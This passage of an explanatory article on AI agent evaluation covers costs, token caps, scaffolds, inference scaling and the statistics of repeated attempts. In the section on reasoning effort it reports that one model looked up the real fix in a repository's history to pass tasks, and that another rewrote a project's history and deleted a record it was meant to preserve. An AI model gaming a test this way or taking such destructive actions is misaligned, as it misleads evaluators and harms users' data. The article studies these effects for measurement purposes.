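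| MLE-bench | o1-preview, $15 / $60 | 2024 | about $5,500 | 75 competitions, including $2,700 for GPUs |

### Why a 50-million-token attempt can cost $10

AISI's costs look surprisingly low beside these figures. It let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, which would cost at least $250 at Claude Opus 5's list price of $5 per million input tokens. Yet attempts cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

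Caching probably explains why even the most expensive attempts cost less than $60. Cache reads on Claude Opus 5 cost $0.50 per million tokens. If an attempt used the whole 50-million-token allowance, with 98% of it cache reads and the rest new input, it would cost about $31 plus the cost of output.

Caching alone can't explain the $10 average, though, because 50 million tokens would cost $25 even if all of them were read from the cache. Most attempts probably ended well before the cap, when the agent either solved the task or gave up. At the rate of $31 for 50 million tokens, $10 would buy about 16 million. AISI may also have lowered the average by using cheaper models for some attempts. These inferences from list prices suggest that a token cap predicts spending poorly. An evaluator who budgeted $250 for each attempt would have set aside 25 times the average cost.

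### Why list prices mislead

Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task to evaluate at maximum effort, about twice the $13.04 for Fable 5.1, even though its token prices were lower. Anthropic had cut input and output prices by 20% and the price of cache reads from $0.25 to $0.20 per million tokens. The benchmarks were the same, and the only change to the index was a correction to the grading of one physics test, so Fable 5.2 must have used far more tokens. It also scored 16 points higher, so the extra tokens were not necessarily wasted.

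The opposite happened with GPT-6 Astra, whose cost per task rose less than its token prices. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra's token prices were two and a half times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cost only about 60% more per task on the Intelligence Index. On a separate set of coding benchmarks, it used a third as many tokens as Sol and cost 15% more, at $7.09 per task.

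Models with the same list prices can also cost very different amounts to evaluate. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were both priced at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and both scored 53 on the index. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 used 78,000, a difference that accounts for about $2.55 of the $4.37 gap. The rest presumably came from input, because Fable 5.1 tends to take more steps. On one set of office tasks, it averaged 60 steps and Astra averaged 24.

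List prices sometimes predict the cost of an evaluation very well. GPT-6.1 Sol's prices are a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, and it cost almost exactly a fifth as much per task. The two ratios matched because the models used similar numbers of tokens, which an evaluator would not have known before running the test.

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026) compared the list prices of eight reasoning models with what they cost to run on 12 tasks. In 32% of the pairwise comparisons (336 in total, if every pair was compared on every task), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. List prices therefore predict which model will be cheaper better than chance, but they are a weak basis for a budget.

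The study also estimated how much each factor contributed to a difference in cost. This is difficult because the effect of a higher price depends on how many tokens the model uses, so the estimate depends on which factor is changed first. If the token count is changed first, extra tokens account for about $580 of the gap between the 2025 bills for GPT-4o and o1, and higher prices account for about $2,080. If prices are changed first, they account for only about $300, because there are few tokens to charge for, and the extra tokens account for about $2,360.

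Neither order is more correct, so the study averages each factor's contribution over every possible order, using a method from game theory called Shapley values. For o1, this assigns about $1,470 of the increase to extra tokens and $1,190 to higher prices. When the study applied the method to its own models, differences in reasoning tokens were the main cause of the reversals.

Reasoning tokens account for a smaller share of the bill in long agent runs. By the estimate above, input tokens made up about half of Fable 5.2's bill for the index. The model generated five times as many output tokens as GPT-6 Astra but processed 17 times as many input tokens. A forecast based only on reasoning tokens would miss much of that difference.

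### How much the scaffold changes the bill

The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. On a benchmark of 300 web-browsing tasks, HAL found that Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while GPT-5 at medium effort with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171, about a ninth as much, and scored 42%. HAL again left out caching discounts, which would probably have narrowed the gap in dollars.

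Exgentic, a project that tests general-purpose agents on several benchmarks, found a 33-fold difference in cost between the cheapest and most expensive configurations. Each configuration pairs a model with a scaffold, so this figure doesn't show how much of the difference came from the scaffold. HAL's comparison has the same weakness, since both the model and the scaffold changed.

The ARC-AGI-3 tests of GPT-6 Astra are better evidence on this point because ARC Prize kept the model and the games the same. At medium effort, the standard scaffold cost 2.5 times as much as the one that used OpenAI's own features. This gap is much smaller than 9-fold or 33-fold, but it still amounted to almost $29,000 on one run.

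Scaffolds also make published costs harder to use. Artificial Analysis runs several of its agent benchmarks in its own scaffold, Stirrup, so that all models work under the same conditions. This makes the comparison fairer, but a company that tests the same model in a different scaffold may pay a very different amount.

### Making a forecast

An evaluator can usually forecast the cost better from a small trial than from a price list. The trial runs a random sample of the tasks with the same model, effort setting and scaffold as the full evaluation, and the evaluator then scales up the cost. The sample has to be random because harder tasks tend to use more tokens. The evaluator also has to add the cost of grading, computers and failed requests, which Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times.

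Even a perfect description of the model and the task would not give an exact cost forecast. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* reports that the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7 when the same model answered the same query several times, so an answer that cost 10 cents on one run might cost nearly a dollar on another.

Over a large benchmark, most of this variation averages out. Suppose the cost of an attempt has a standard deviation as large as its average, so that an attempt with an expected cost of $1 is typically off by about $1. If the attempts are independent, the relative error in the total is

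*relative error = 1 / √(number of attempts)*

The error is about 3% for 1,000 questions and 18% for 30 tasks. The same formula applies to the trial, so a sample of 50 tasks would predict the average cost to within about 14%, though the error could be larger, as with any sample. Agent evaluations often include a few extremely long attempts, which can make the error much larger. AISI's most expensive attempts, for example, cost several times its average.

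The formula also assumes that the trial uses the same model as the full evaluation. A trial with Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort would have underestimated the cost of testing Fable 5.2 by half, however many tasks it included. This is a problem for anyone who has to budget for testing a model before its developer releases it.

A spending cap avoids the need for an exact forecast, but a cap high enough for very long tasks may not help much with budgeting. For its MirrorCode leaderboard, Epoch AI runs 15 medium and large programs in two programming languages, with three attempts at each, for 90 attempts in total. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 10 billion tokens would cost at least $2,000 even if they were all cache reads, so an evaluator would need at least $180,000 to guarantee every attempt its full allowance. The actual bill should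 be much lower if most attempts finish early, but the evaluator can't know how much lower until some have run.

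## How much does a small budget hide?

A low budget cap on each attempt would keep the evaluation cheap and its cost predictable. But an agent that reaches the cap gets the same failing score whether it was making no progress or was a few steps from finishing. If performance is still improving with budget at the cap, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

A small budget hides much more on some tasks than on others. When AISI used larger budgets than published evaluations normally do, scores rose by about 12 percentage points on hard mathematics and academic questions but hardly changed on medical ones. On cyber tasks, a larger budget cap raised the estimated length of task that a leading model could complete from about 2 hours of human work to 14.

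Published results often omit the inference budget, so readers can't tell how much a small budget lowered the score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 sources of results on the benchmarks it studied, including developers' announcements and leaderboards. Of these, 69% didn't report a token limit, 77% didn't report a time limit and 93% didn't report a cost limit.

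### AISI's large-budget study

To measure the effect, the same team, mostly from AISI, ran six models on five benchmarks with higher caps than usual. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The team also reused AISI's earlier data from two cyber tests, one covering ten models and the other five.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Cap per attempt (tokens) |
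|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Complete technical jobs through a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Make changes to real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems, using code | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Answer expert academic questions | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Respond to medical questions, scored on doctors' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
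| Cyber CTFs | Break into a small system and find a hidden "flag" | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

On the five main benchmarks, each model made five attempts at each task with feedback and five without. With feedback, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, it was told how many points it had earned. Without feedback, it got only a message confirming receipt. Either way, it could revise its answer and submit again, up to 999 times, until it ran out of tokens or a second model flagged it as repeating itself. The scaffold compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. All the cyber attempts had feedback.

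If every attempt had used its full cap, one pass through the five main benchmarks would have taken 5.48 billion tokens. For six models, two conditions and five attempts, the ceiling was

*5.48 billion × 6 × 2 × 5 = 328.8 billion tokens*

Even if all of those tokens had been cache reads at Claude Opus 5's price of $0.50 per million, they would have cost about $164,000. Actual use was lower. SWE-Bench Pro accounts for more than half of the ceiling, but only 8% of its attempts without feedback and 0.3% of those with feedback ran out of tokens. TerminalBench had the highest shares, about a third without feedback and 13% with it. Attempts that didn't run out of tokens ended early because the model had solved the task or kept giving the same answer.

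### How the curve works

For each attempt, the researchers recorded the best score the model reached and the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The attempt counts as zero before that point and as the best score from then on. The capability curve is the average over all *N* attempts:

*S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of the best scores that attempts had reached by token t*

The curve can never fall, because a later wrong answer does not cancel an earlier right one.

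That rule is generous when there is no feedback. A model might find the right answer and then abandon it for a wrong one, which would mislead a user who saw only the final answer. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, solve rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench and did not change on SWE-Bench Pro. The effect of larger budgets was the same under all three rules, so the generous scoring affects the height of the curves more than their shape.

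To test for a plateau, the researchers compared the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

*growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2*

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a curve counts as having plateaued if the value is below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this means the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points.

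On a small benchmark, one lucky attempt can determine whether a curve counts as still rising. Each model made only 60 FrontierMath attempts per condition, so a single success late in the run adds 1.7 points, which is enough. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, it takes two late successes out of 500 attempts.

By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On HLE without feedback, five of the six models levelled off, but none before the usual limit of 64,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

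### Gains over the usual budgets

The next table shows how much the average score rose between the usual published budget and AISI's cap, with both feedback conditions combined. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
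| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose by 1.3 points, but AISI's cap was only 1.4 times the usual budget. Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench scores rose faster than HLE scores, which is why every model failed the plateau test on TerminalBench. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench were close to flat.

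The ± figures for FrontierMath and HLE are almost as large as the gains. They probably reflect differences between the six models, since a model's score cannot fall as the budget grows. The FrontierMath sample has only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems, and the newer models may have seen some of the 12 in training.

For the two software benchmarks, the usual budget in the table is the top of a wide range. TerminalBench limits time rather than tokens, and 7.3 million tokens corresponds to its longest limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, and the bottom of the range is about 930,000 tokens. SWE-Bench Pro evaluations allow 50 to 250 steps, or roughly 470,000 to 16 million tokens. An evaluator using a budget near the bottom of either range would miss much more than the table shows.

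This explains why AISI's July blog post gives a far larger figure for the same two benchmarks, a rise of about 25% in performance on software tasks when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Most of that rise must have come at budgets smaller than those the table covers.

The blog's percentages are also probably relative increases rather than percentage points. It reports a rise of about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks, also starting from 1 million tokens, but scores on FrontierMath and HLE each rose by less than 12 points in the study. If the software figure is relative too, it equals about 13 points, because the models solved roughly two thirds of the software tasks at the caps.

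Time limits can also hide capability. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on an updated TerminalBench ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with one scaffold to 68% with another. At the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower with the Terminus-2 scaffold than with OpenAI's own Codex. Extending the limits up to 32-fold closed most of that gap, so Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower. Scores then levelled off, and for most models few of the remaining failures were timeouts.

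### Why newer models lose more

A fixed cap hides more of some models' ability than others'. McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts. Reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to do so.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excluded The Last Ones. They had greater reliability on all but HealthBench, and greater efficiency on only four. Much of their advantage was on hard tasks, where a small budget is most likely to cut them off. If they had mainly become more efficient, a fixed cap would have exaggerated their progress.

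The improvement is uneven. According to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### Cyber tasks

AISI first raised the problem in March 2026, in a study with Irregular, an AI security company. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. If that share holds for the full suite of 71 tasks, it amounts to about six tasks. Models released since November 2025 gained more from the larger budget than older ones.

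Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That budget is 25 times larger, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over 5 points. If the pattern continued, gaining another 25 points would require 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

The same effect appears in The Last Ones, a long cyber attack task. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. In later data, two of the five models plateaued. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off at a low score, while Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, levelled off after completing most of the steps. No model finished the whole attack with a budget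 below 30 million tokens.

These results may show only that longer tasks take more tokens, rather than that a model gets better at a task by thinking about it for longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the two effects. A token cap has the same result either way, since an agent that needs 30 million tokens to finish will fail at 10 million.

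### How far can the time horizon be trusted?

AISI found that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of current frontier models on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds a set share of the time, which is 80% in AISI's estimates.

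The larger cap also makes progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Using the smaller cap, AISI had earlier estimated that cyber horizons doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them every 2.9 months, though this is only an illustration because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period.

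Time horizons have very wide error bars. METR, the research organisation that developed the best-known version of this measure, uses a 50% success rate and mostly software tasks. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an 11-fold spread. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

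The interval for Opus 4.5 is wide enough to contain AISI's sevenfold increase, so the 14-hour figure could easily be off by several hours. The direction of the change is much more certain, because AISI estimated the horizons from success rates cut off at each cap, and a larger cap could only add successes. Many errors, such as a poor estimate of how long a task takes a person, would also affect both horizons.

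### What happens without feedback

Feedback on correctness is often missing in real use. Someone who could tell a model that its answer to an exam question is wrong would usually know the right answer already. On HLE, scores rose by 15.5 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens with feedback and by 8.3 without it, so the combined figure of 11.9 overstates the gain for most uses that resemble answering exam questions.

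Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on FrontierMath rose 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without it. TerminalBench scores also rose about the same amount either way, perhaps because an agent with a command line can run its own checks.

Feedback is also more realistic in cyber tasks, since an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked. AISI's cyber results therefore seem a fair guide to what a persistent attacker could get from these models, at least on tasks like those tested.

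Allowing up to 999 answers could also inflate scores, because a careless grader might eventually accept a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues checked this on HLE by having two stronger models regrade a sample. The original grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers but rejected 12% of the correct ones, so the HLE scores were, if anything, slightly too low.

A smaller experiment suggests that feedback also affects the value of higher reasoning effort. *SWE-Test* (2026) measures how well models find software vulnerabilities. With feedback, GLM-5.1 passed 25% of attempts at low effort, 28% at medium and 38% at high. Without feedback, the rates were 7%, 3% and 18%. Each rate comes from 60 attempts, so the drop from low to medium effort without feedback is a difference of two attempts. The advantage of feedback at high effort is much harder to attribute to chance.

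### When higher effort does not help

A larger cap lets an agent continue for longer, while a higher effort setting changes how it works from the first step. Raising the effort setting can therefore lower scores.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Accuracy at higher effort was equal or lower in 21 of them, though the abstract describes this as a reduction in most runs. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, at least 21 declines would occur by chance about one time in five. The result is therefore better evidence that higher effort often failed to help than that it did harm.

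The "high" setting was also modest. For Anthropic's models, it allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens, compared with 16,000 per model call in AISI's study. HAL tested models from 2025, and its results provide little evidence of how current models would perform with much larger budgets.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on TerminalBench and found that higher effort usually helped on average, but models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high effort, it solved five new tasks and failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. These results came from only one run per task at each setting. In a follow-up with four runs, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce them, so most were probably noise.

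Some failures do have a clear cause. In one TerminalBench task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software project. It passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it did more checking, but failed because it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve.

Sun and colleagues also found that higher effort can inflate a model's score because the model looks up the answer more often. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contains each project's history, which can include the real fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra high effort dropped from 77% to 59%.

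Other tests show that the effect depends on both the model and the task. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. Kimi's pass rate fell from 52% to 27% on tasks that required an agent to notice a problem nobody had assigned to it. At high effort, it wrote more but used its tools less. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) analysed 140 runs and found that the clearest effect of higher effort was greater use of resources, and that more expensive runs were not consistently better.

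Researchers call it "overthinking" when a model abandons a correct answer after more reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) made two small open models think for up to 16,000 tokens about 60 competition mathematics problems. The better model's accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000.

A drop of 0.9 points is weak evidence that overthinking lowers scores, because it is only about half a problem out of 60. It also doesn't fit the paper's other figures, which show 79 answers changing from right to wrong after 12,000 tokens and 24 changing from wrong to right. That would be a far larger net loss. Overthinking may well occur on individual questions, but these results don't establish how much it lowers scores.

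### Does scaling hold for software?

AISI acknowledged in March that METR's results might not show the same continued gains on software tasks. METR's evidence on this is indirect, because it comes from changing the scaffold rather than the token cap. METR (2026) compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the specialised coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither tool gave a longer time horizon, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This shows that a more elaborate setup doesn't always help, but the experiment didn't test whether a larger budget would.

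AISI's own, more direct results on SWE-Bench Pro show almost no gain beyond 16 million tokens, but TerminalBench scores kept rising, so no single rule covers all software tasks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it examined.

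### One long attempt or several short ones

A plateau may also apply to only one way of spending the budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together used the same number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | Solved with one long attempt | Solved with ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
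| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counted as solved if its score was about the median or higher. Longer attempts had helped least on HealthBench, but splitting the budget into ten short, fresh attempts raised its result by 28 points. To get that gain in practice, someone would have to recognise the best of the ten answers, which is difficult for medical advice. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

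METR staff saw a similar pattern on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr explains that scores from single attempts typically level off, while the best score keeps improving as the number of attempts grows. joelbkr adds that the limits of using more tokens are still unclear.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) worked out when starting over becomes a better use of tokens than continuing. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, where a solution can always improve. They rated the solutions with Elo, the chess system that turns wins and losses into ratings.

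Independent attempts have a predictable Elo gain. If one group contains *n* attempts and another contains *m*, the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of them. The first group therefore wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*), which corresponds to an Elo advantage of

*400 × log₁₀(n/m)*

Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 Elo points. Several agents beat that rate early in a session, when they could build on their own work. All of them kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but by then they were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase. On a shape-packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens across three sessions scored 264 points more than one long session and 355 more than ten short ones.

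## How many repeated attempts does a reliable result need?

The number of attempts needed depends on the evaluation, because extra attempts reduce some errors but not others. Eight attempts per task barely improve an estimate of how a model would do on new tasks, but they can make a comparison between two models much more precise. Showing that a failure is rarer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts with no failures.

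### Why scores change from run to run

A model picks each token partly at random, so the same agent can take different steps each time it attempts a task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent scored 0 out of 28 points on a task in one attempt and 19 in another.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs of a whole benchmark. They tested three open models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a gain of two or three points from a single run may just be luck.

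Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, which in theory removes the randomness. Small rounding differences in the computation can change a token, and everything after it can then change too. In one pair of attempts, the first 93 tokens of the model's output were identical. The model then wrote that it would "search for" a piece of code in one attempt and "check" the source code in the other. It then looked in different places, and only the second attempt succeeded.

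### What more attempts buy

Two things make a score uncertain. Tasks differ in difficulty, so a different set of tasks would have given a different score, and the model's luck varies on each task. For *N* tasks with *k* attempts each,

*variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks / k) / N*

The variance between tasks is the spread of the model's true success rates. The variance within tasks is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the model solves a given task. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. Running more attempts per task reduces only the within-task part, which comes from luck, while adding more tasks reduces both parts.

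METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how consistently GPT-5 solved tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to its time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved about a third, and sometimes solved the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, the average score is 50%, the variance between tasks is 1/6 and the variance within tasks is 1/12.

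| Design | Total attempts | Standard error for all tasks of this kind | Standard error for exactly these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 attempt each | 100 | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 tasks, 8 attempts each | 800 | 4.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 800 tasks, 1 attempt each | 800 | 1.8 points | 1.0 points |

If the tasks represent a larger population, as most benchmarks are meant to, eight attempts per task are a poor use of money, because even unlimited attempts would only lower the error to 4.1 points. If only these 100 tasks matter, as they might to a company with a fixed list of jobs for an agent, the variance between tasks no longer adds to the error, and repeated attempts are an effective way to reduce what remains.

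METR makes six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 attempts in all, but passing all six doesn't prove that a model always solves a task. A model with a true success rate of 90% on a task would still pass all six attempts 53% of the time. Some tasks in GPT-5's "always" group may therefore belong in the "sometimes" group.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of variance for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems. With five attempts per problem, about 80% of problems had the same result every time. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the error bars by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. For the GPT-5 example, the reduction is 18%.

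Those models answered in a single step at a low temperature, and agents may vary more. One of Bjarnason's agents, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. By the formula, random variation between runs accounts for about half of the variance in a single run's score, and unlimited repetition would narrow the error bars by about 29%. These estimates are rough because the standard deviation comes from only ten runs.

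Evaluators can also get the error bars wrong by treating five attempts at each of 99 problems as 495 independent tests. Zhou and colleagues found that this made the error bars about half as wide as they should be for estimating performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as needed for the same 99 problems. With the correct error bars for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent entries on their leaderboard were too close to rank.

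### Comparing two models

Repetition helps evaluators much more when they compare two models than when they score one. If both models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one model's result from the other's on each task. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variance between tasks cancels out. Random variation between attempts then makes up a larger share of the remaining variance, and repetition reduces it.

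Suppose a second model performs the same as GPT-5 in the example on the tasks GPT-5 always or never solves, but solves the uncertain third 60% of the time instead of 50%. Its true lead is 3.3 points. With 100 tasks and one attempt each, the standard error of the measured lead is 4.1 points, so the evaluation can't reliably detect the lead. Eight attempts per task reduce the error to 1.5 points, close to the 1.4 points from 800 tasks with one attempt each. If an evaluator gave the two models different sets of 100 tasks, the error would still be about 6 points after eight attempts per task.

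Real models don't match this neatly, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern across many benchmarks and pairs of models. In paired comparisons, luck usually contributed more to the error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, a lead with one attempt and no pairing typically has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing the results or averaging over many attempts lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

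Bjarnason and colleagues worked out how many runs a comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Their figures follow from

*runs per agent = 15.7 × (standard deviation between runs / improvement)²*

At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. With 500 problems per run, the two agents together would make 9,000 or 36,000 attempts. At HAL's average of $1.84 per attempt, those attempts would cost about $17,000 or $66,000. These run counts account only for random variation between runs on the same 500 problems, so even a reliably detected improvement might not carry over to other software.

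### Succeeding once or every time

An average score of 50% could mean that an agent solves the same half of its tasks on every attempt, or that it solves each task on half of its attempts. Two other measures distinguish these cases. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed.

If an evaluator has made *m* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded, the unbiased estimates are

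*pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)*

*pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)*

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The benchmark's result is the average over its tasks. For example, suppose 3 of 10 attempts succeeded. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 21 of those contain no success, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The estimate of pass^5 is zero, because no group of five can consist entirely of successes. A simpler calculation, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 83% for pass@5, but that method is too low on average. The unbiased formulas need at least *k* attempts, so five attempts per task can't provide an estimate for eight.

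| Agent and tasks | *k* | All *k* succeed (pass^k) | One attempt | At least one succeeds (pass@k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in the example above | 8 | 33.5% | 50.0% | 66.5% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral 2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

Pass@k is usually more relevant for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. But it overstates the danger if a failed attempt would alert the victim, or if the attacker can't tell which attempt worked. Pass^k matters more for dependability. For example, a company that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to succeed with every customer.

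On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% when all eight attempts must succeed, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). If the agent had been 60% likely to succeed on every task, it would have passed all eight attempts on only 1.7% of them (0.6⁸). It must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and much less reliable on others.

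### What eight repetitions would cost

The same article estimates that repeating HAL's $40,000 evaluation eight times would raise the cost to about $320,000. That is simple multiplication.

If HAL's tasks varied like those in the GPT-5 example, spending the extra $280,000 would reduce the error in predicting a model's score on new tasks by only 16%, but it could reduce the error in comparing two similar models by more than 60%. HAL could also estimate pass^8, which it can't do from one attempt per task.

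Spending the money on new tasks instead would improve the prediction more, but someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best balance:

*best number of attempts = √((variance within tasks / variance between tasks) × (cost of a new task / cost of an attempt))*

In the GPT-5 example, the first ratio is one half. If a new task cost $1,000 to create and an attempt cost $10, the best number of attempts per task would be about seven. If the evaluator planned to test ten models, each task would cost only $100 per model, and the best number would fall to about two. If new tasks were free, the evaluator should make one attempt at each of as many tasks as possible.

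### Ruling out rare failures

Some failures matter even when they are very rare, such as an agent deleting a customer's records. If an agent fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n, with 95% confidence*

A hundred attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which would cost $30,000 at $10 each, AISI's average for long agent tasks. Ruling out 1 in a million would cost $30 million. If one attempt failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts. The evaluator would then need about 4,700 attempts in total, with no other failures, to rule out 1 in 1,000.

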